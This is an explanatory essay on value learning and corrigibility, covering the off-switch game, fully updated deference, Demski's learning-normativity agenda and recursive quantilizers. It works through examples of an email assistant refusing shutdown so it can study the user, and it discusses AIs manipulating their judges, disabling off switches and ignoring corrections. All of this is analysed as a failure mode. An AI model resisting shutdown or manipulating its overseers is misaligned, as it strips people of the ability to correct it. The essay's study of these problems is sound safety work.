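*Policy Alignment*, drawing on work by Stuart Armstrong, explains that a learner has to estimate people's values and their rationality together, or it will take all their mistakes for preferences. This is difficult because the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two. If judges approve the deletion, they may care little about old photos, or they may care a lot and have ruled carelessly. The rulings can't show which is true, so the assistant has to rely on an assumption, and that assumption is part of its procedure.

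In *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, Yudkowsky (2017) wrote that nobody had proposed a satisfactory fixed rule for turning observations of people into the right goal, even in principle. Having the AI learn the rule doesn't remove the problem, because fallible people still have to signal which rules are correct. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a good rule for learning values could be much simpler than the values themselves.

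Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks critics understate this advantage. In an exchange printed in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), he compares it to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress over guessing the answer. The comparison is fair only in part, because anyone can check a square root by squaring it, but there is no equally simple way to check a learned goal.

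### Why an uncertain AI defers

Defenders can reply that a flawed procedure matters less if the AI doubts its own conclusions, because it will keep listening. Russell's group builds on this idea with *assistance games*. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists their three principles: the AI's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what those are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

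Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when such an AI lets people stop it. The AI has a plan whose value to a person is *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the plan and let the person decide. If the person always blocks bad plans and allows good ones, asking beats the AI's next best option by

min{P(*U* > 0) × E[*U* | *U* > 0], P(*U* < 0) × E[−*U* | *U* < 0]}.

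The first term is what the AI would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. Neither can be negative, so asking is never worse than doing either. But if the AI is certain that the plan is good, the second term is zero and the AI gains nothing by asking.

Suppose deleting some photos is worth 10 points if the user wants it and −20 if not.

| Assistant's confidence that the user wants it | Act at once | Ask a faultless judge | Ask a judge who errs 5% of the time |
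|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 7.4 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

At 80% confidence the assistant asks either judge. At 99% it still asks the faultless judge but bypasses the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this kind of result and say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the table uses the assistant's own confidence, so an assistant that is wrongly 99% sure behaves just like one that is rightly 99% sure. *The Veto Variable* (2026) states that deference weakens if the AI is overconfident or regards people as irrational.

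Giving the judges more information doesn't always help either. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an AI always has a reason to defer to a person who knows everything it knows, and has no reason to defer if it knows everything the person knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make the AI defer less.

### When the AI expects to learn nothing more

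An uncertain AI defers to people because they know something it doesn't. Critics point out that it could learn what they know and then stop deferring, a problem called *fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates this with a joke about an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People argue that it should let them switch it off, since only they know the colour, but it no longer needs them once it asks and they answer "red".

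A more ordinary version could happen with a full photo library. Suppose the email assistant's procedure allows three equally likely theories: the user wants the old photos deleted, the blurry ones deleted, or all of them compressed. Under each theory, the matching action is worth 10 points and the other two are worth nothing. If the assistant stops and people take over, the result is worth 6 points under every theory, because people know what they want but work slowly. The assistant could also refuse to stop, study the user for a week and then act, losing one point for the delay. But the user actually wants to keep every original, which isn't among the theories, and any of the three actions would do 10 points of harm.

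| What the assistant does | Value it expects | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a theory and acts | 3.3 | −10 |
| Stops and lets people take over | 6 | 6 |
| Refuses to stop, studies the user, then acts | 9 | −11 |

The assistant would stop if it had only the first two options, as the designers of assistance games hope. The third option makes it resist immediately, while it is still unsure, because it can foresee that it will know more later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted in 2016 that an AI with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and only then decide.

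A good reply is that the fault in this example lies in leaving the truth out of the assistant's starting theories. Suppose the assistant also considers that the user wants to keep every original, and gives each of the four theories a one-in-four chance. After a week it learns that the fourth is true and leaves the photos alone. Its refusal to stop is now worth 9 to the user instead of 6. On this view, the AI's plan to learn more is harmless or even helpful. Defenders who take this view can still worry about competition, because developers might rather put effort into making an AI effective than into keeping its beliefs accurate.

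Russell answers in much the same way. He argues that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its developers had ruled out the alternatives. And if its goal were slightly off, so that people got 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably still do far better than by their own efforts. Yudkowsky replies that the AI doesn't have to become certain, because it stops learning once more evidence isn't worth gathering. He expects any rule that people now know how to write to leave the AI far from human values at that point.

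Russell's 99.9% figure describes the outcome after the AI has optimized, so it depends on a small error in the goal staying small. The clinic's first rule was nearly right on every case judges had scored, yet the AI did serious harm by following it to the end of its range.

Russell also objects that refusing to stop may not be harmless, in which case the AI should ask first. If all the assistant's theories included a four-point penalty for overriding people, refusing would be worth 5 points and stopping 6, so the assistant would stop. But if the stakes were ten times as large, with 100 points for the right action and 60 for stopping, refusing would be worth 95 after the same penalties, and the assistant would refuse.

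Uncertainty therefore still leaves developers with the hardest part of the task, which is writing a procedure that would give the right answer in the limit of infinite data. Many people want a correctable AI precisely because they doubt that anyone can write such a procedure. But it might be enough for the procedure to reliably teach an AI that people want to be able to correct it, because mistakes about photos would then matter much less.

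Developers can also choose which way to err. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a robot obeys less than it should when its model of human preferences lacks relevant features, and more than it should when the model includes irrelevant ones. A procedure that allows for too many considerations is therefore safer in this respect than one that allows for too few, although, according to the paper, a wrong model can easily distort both obedience and value.

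### Whether the evidence ever runs out

Defenders of precedents might hope that an AI will always have something to learn, since the world keeps producing new cases. Suppose the AI loses one point for asking for a ruling and 50 for a wrong action. After *n* approvals in a row for one kind of action, a simple estimate of the chance that judges will reject the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). Asking is worthwhile as long as the expected loss from acting without asking, 50/(*n* + 2), is more than 1, so the AI stops asking about that kind of action after 48 approvals and restarts the count when it meets a new kind.

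But the procedure determines what counts as a new kind. If it groups deleting someone's only photos with deleting temporary files, the assistant may already have its 48 approvals. Endless new cases keep changing the extension rule, but they won't necessarily expose a bad way of grouping cases. They also don't correct a learner that seeks approval, since each one gives it more practice at predicting judges.

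A better reason to keep asking is that judges change their minds. If there is a 5% chance each year that judges will reverse their view of some action, the chance that an old approval is out of date reaches 2% after about five months. At that point another ruling is worth requesting, so the assistant keeps checking indefinitely. This works only if the procedure treats a reversal as new information about what the AI should do. A procedure that aims at the values people held when developers launched the AI would discount the reversal as an error. An AI that learns its goal while pursuing it may also try to influence its judges. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, includes deliberate manipulation of the learning process among the dangers.

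Changing cases and judges can keep an AI uncertain for as long as it runs, but they can't change its assumptions about what a ruling means unless the procedure allows rulings to revise those assumptions.

### Learning at every level

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2020 that it should. *Learning Normativity* is a research agenda for AIs that learn *normativity*, or correct behaviour, when no source is fully reliable. Demski's main example is language. Children hear many mistakes, adults correct them imperfectly, and nobody can state all the rules of English grammar, yet nearly everyone learns to speak well.

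The agenda starts by assuming that any ruling may be wrong, and the AI should be able to discover that whole kinds of ruling are unreliable. Demski suggests that an AI might learn that a person's judgments are worse just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means unusual and sometimes means bad. It should then be able to reinterpret what people have already told it.

Demski also gives up on a perfect loss function, the formula that scores how well a learner is doing. Developers who can't write down human values may have the AI learn them, but then they must specify how it learns. If it learns that too, they must specify how it learns to learn, and so on, though each step gains something. Demski therefore wants a single learner that accepts feedback at every level and carries lessons between levels. For instance, a preference for simple explanations is useful at nearly every level.

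Finally, people should be able to judge how the AI reasons as well as what it concludes. Demski argues that verdicts on answers alone can't eliminate manipulation, because a theory that equates human values with the feedback people give will predict that feedback accurately. People would have to reject that theory as a way of thinking. In the example with 100 rulings, such a rejection could outweigh odds of 18,000 to 1.

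The AI would also have to generalize from the rejection, which standard methods don't do. Suppose a learner gives four theories a 25% chance each, and two of them involve manipulating people in slightly different ways. If people reject one of the manipulative theories, the other three each rise to 33% under ordinary probability theory, including the second manipulative one. With thousands of such theories, people would have to find and remove every one.

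In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski rejects having a separate supervisor watch the AI's reasoning, because nobody would oversee the supervisor, whose own theories could be just as bad. A reader suggested a component that reads a log of the system's thoughts and occasionally modifies itself too. Demski didn't think the obstacle would necessarily take years to overcome, but pointed out that the system's trust in a theory could then depend on that theory, and that it is unclear how such a system should update.

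In a 2021 review with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, Jérémy argues that a learner that judges its own methods depends heavily on where it starts, and that nothing guarantees different self-examining learners will reach the same conclusions. The review also questions the language example, because journalism and fiction have different standards and no single ideal of correct English covers both. Courts in different countries develop different law, so the lack of one ideal may be tolerable. Dependence on the starting point is more serious, because developers choose the starting point before the learner receives any rulings.

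### Recursive quantilizers

To show that the agenda wasn't hopeless, Demski sketched a system built from quantilizers. Developers normally choose how a quantilizer scores options, its trusted distribution and the fraction it samples from. In a *recursive quantilizer*, all three come from other candidate systems.

1. People provide a starting collection of candidate systems. Each candidate can answer ordinary questions, and also has its own proposals for the score, the distribution and the fraction.
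2. The method draws three candidates at random. It takes the score from one, the distribution from another and the fraction from the third, and uses them to select a new candidate.
3. It repeats this many times to form a new collection, then builds another collection from that one, until further rounds make no difference.

The final candidates have passed the standards of earlier candidates, which passed the standards of candidates before them. People can give feedback on answers, on ways of scoring answers, or on ways of scoring those scores. The system uses all of this feedback as evidence about which starting collections are good.

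Demski admits two failures. The first is that the system can't properly reinterpret feedback. Somebody has to translate each piece of feedback into a change in the system's beliefs, and that translation is still a fixed procedure, which stays the same however much the system later learns about what people mean.

Second, feedback may not reach the whole process. Harmful candidates in the starting collection could select successors that look harmless but contain subtle bugs, and then disappear. People who inspected the final collection would find none of the original harmful candidates to reject. They could remove harmful candidates at the start, but since nothing selected those candidates, the system would learn nothing general from their removal.

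*Recursive Quantilizers II* proposes a fix in which the first round takes human feedback literally and later rounds may interpret it more intelligently. Demski hopes people can always correct the system, even though it can decide that they meant something other than what they said. But this works only in the ideal version, which has all its feedback from the start. In a practical version, feedback arrives over time, and Demski warns that a partly trained system could easily start ignoring feedback on matters where it is sure people are mistaken.

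The repetition also weakens the safety guarantee, as it does when an ordinary quantilizer makes many decisions. If the trusted distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, six rounds of sampling from the top 10% could raise the upper limit on that risk to 100%. The system might become better at recognizing catastrophes in later rounds, which would keep the total risk small, but Demski has not proved this and came to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point.

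A later version of the agenda sets a simpler requirement, *complete feedback*. Imagine an AI whose beliefs come from a market in which many small programs bet on statements. Trainers can add any program they like, including one that cancels another's bets, so they can oppose any part of the system's thinking. But in ordinary reinforcement learning, trainers can change only the rewards and what the AI observes, and neither can rule out the theory that whatever earns reward is good.

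Complete feedback would let people reject the approval reading, but only if they noticed it. The AI also needs some idea of which feedback is legitimate, so that it doesn't manipulate people into giving the feedback it prefers. If that idea is wrong, the AI might modify itself to ignore valid corrections. How to prevent both problems at once remains an open question.

### Whether a good-enough reading would do

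All these schemes ask people to judge methods of reasoning, and people may be bad at it. When they think abstractly, they often overlook considerations that would be obvious in a particular case. A panel might endorse the principle that an assistant should respect what users usually prefer, and see the problem only when the assistant follows it and deletes somebody's wedding photos. Demski would reply that people need not judge every level, since a lesson about manipulation at one level should carry over to the rest. This carryover depends on the AI generalizing correctly from a few examples.

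An AI may also not need to learn at every level. If it had a reasonable idea of being helpful, it might ask when it was unsure, and developers could improve how it interprets feedback as its abilities grew. In situations they had not already approved, it could fall back on a safe default. This approach needs a method that works somewhat beyond the AI's current abilities, though not for every possible AI, and people must be able to notice and repair any failures.

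A common way to read imperfect feedback shows both the appeal and the limits of "good enough". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use it to describe a person who sometimes makes mistakes:

P(person allows the plan) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable person. The formula stops an AI from treating one ruling as the final word, and it works well when mistakes are rarer than correct judgments. But it always treats the more common verdict as the better one. If the harm in a plan is hard to see and 60% of judges allow it, the formula infers that *U* is about 0.4β, so the plan looks beneficial. More judges of the same kind would only make the AI surer. Developers could replace the formula once they found such cases, though an AI that had already acted on a wrong conclusion might leave them less to repair.

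### Rulings about method

Courts also have procedures for learning from past decisions, and they sometimes rule on those procedures. From 1898 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, treated its own earlier decisions as binding, but in 1966 it announced that it would depart from them when that seemed right. In *Pepper v Hart* (1992) it relaxed a rule against consulting parliamentary debates to interpret unclear statutes. The case concerned the tax that schoolteachers owed on reduced fees for their sons, and the teachers won partly because of what a minister had told Parliament. A change of method can therefore decide a case even when the statute stays the same.

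A change of method also raises the question of whether older decisions still stand. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to government agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes, as they had done for forty years. It added that this didn't by itself overturn earlier cases that had relied on the old method. An AI that accepts rulings about method would also need to be told whether decisions made under the old method still stand.

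Suppose judges tell the email assistant to disregard any approval they gave without knowing an important fact. If the instruction applies to old rulings too, the two misled approvals drop out of the hundred. The evidence for the approval reading falls from 18,000 to 1 to about 7 to 1, and a modest starting preference for the other reading would outweigh it. To reassess old rulings this way, the assistant must have kept the facts of each case. Judges also need to see enough of its reasoning to realize that the method was at fault.

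However, the assistant must first use its old procedure to understand the instruction. An approval-seeking assistant may treat the instruction as one more clue about what pleases judges. Courts face a similar circularity when they rule on their own powers. Hart observed in *The Concept of Law* that the authority for such a ruling may come only afterwards, when people accept it. Legislatures can also override a court's method, and judges eventually retire, so the final check on how a court reads its precedents lies partly outside the court.

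An AI also needs an outside check, and the obvious one is for its developers to be able to replace the procedure without needing the AI to agree that it is wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that programming errors in a value learner can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. Carey recommends looking for systems that would obey as long as one small, verified module worked, even if the rest of what they had learned about human values was wrong. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to alter any goal so that an AI pursuing it will accept updates, whether or not the AI is uncertain about what people want.
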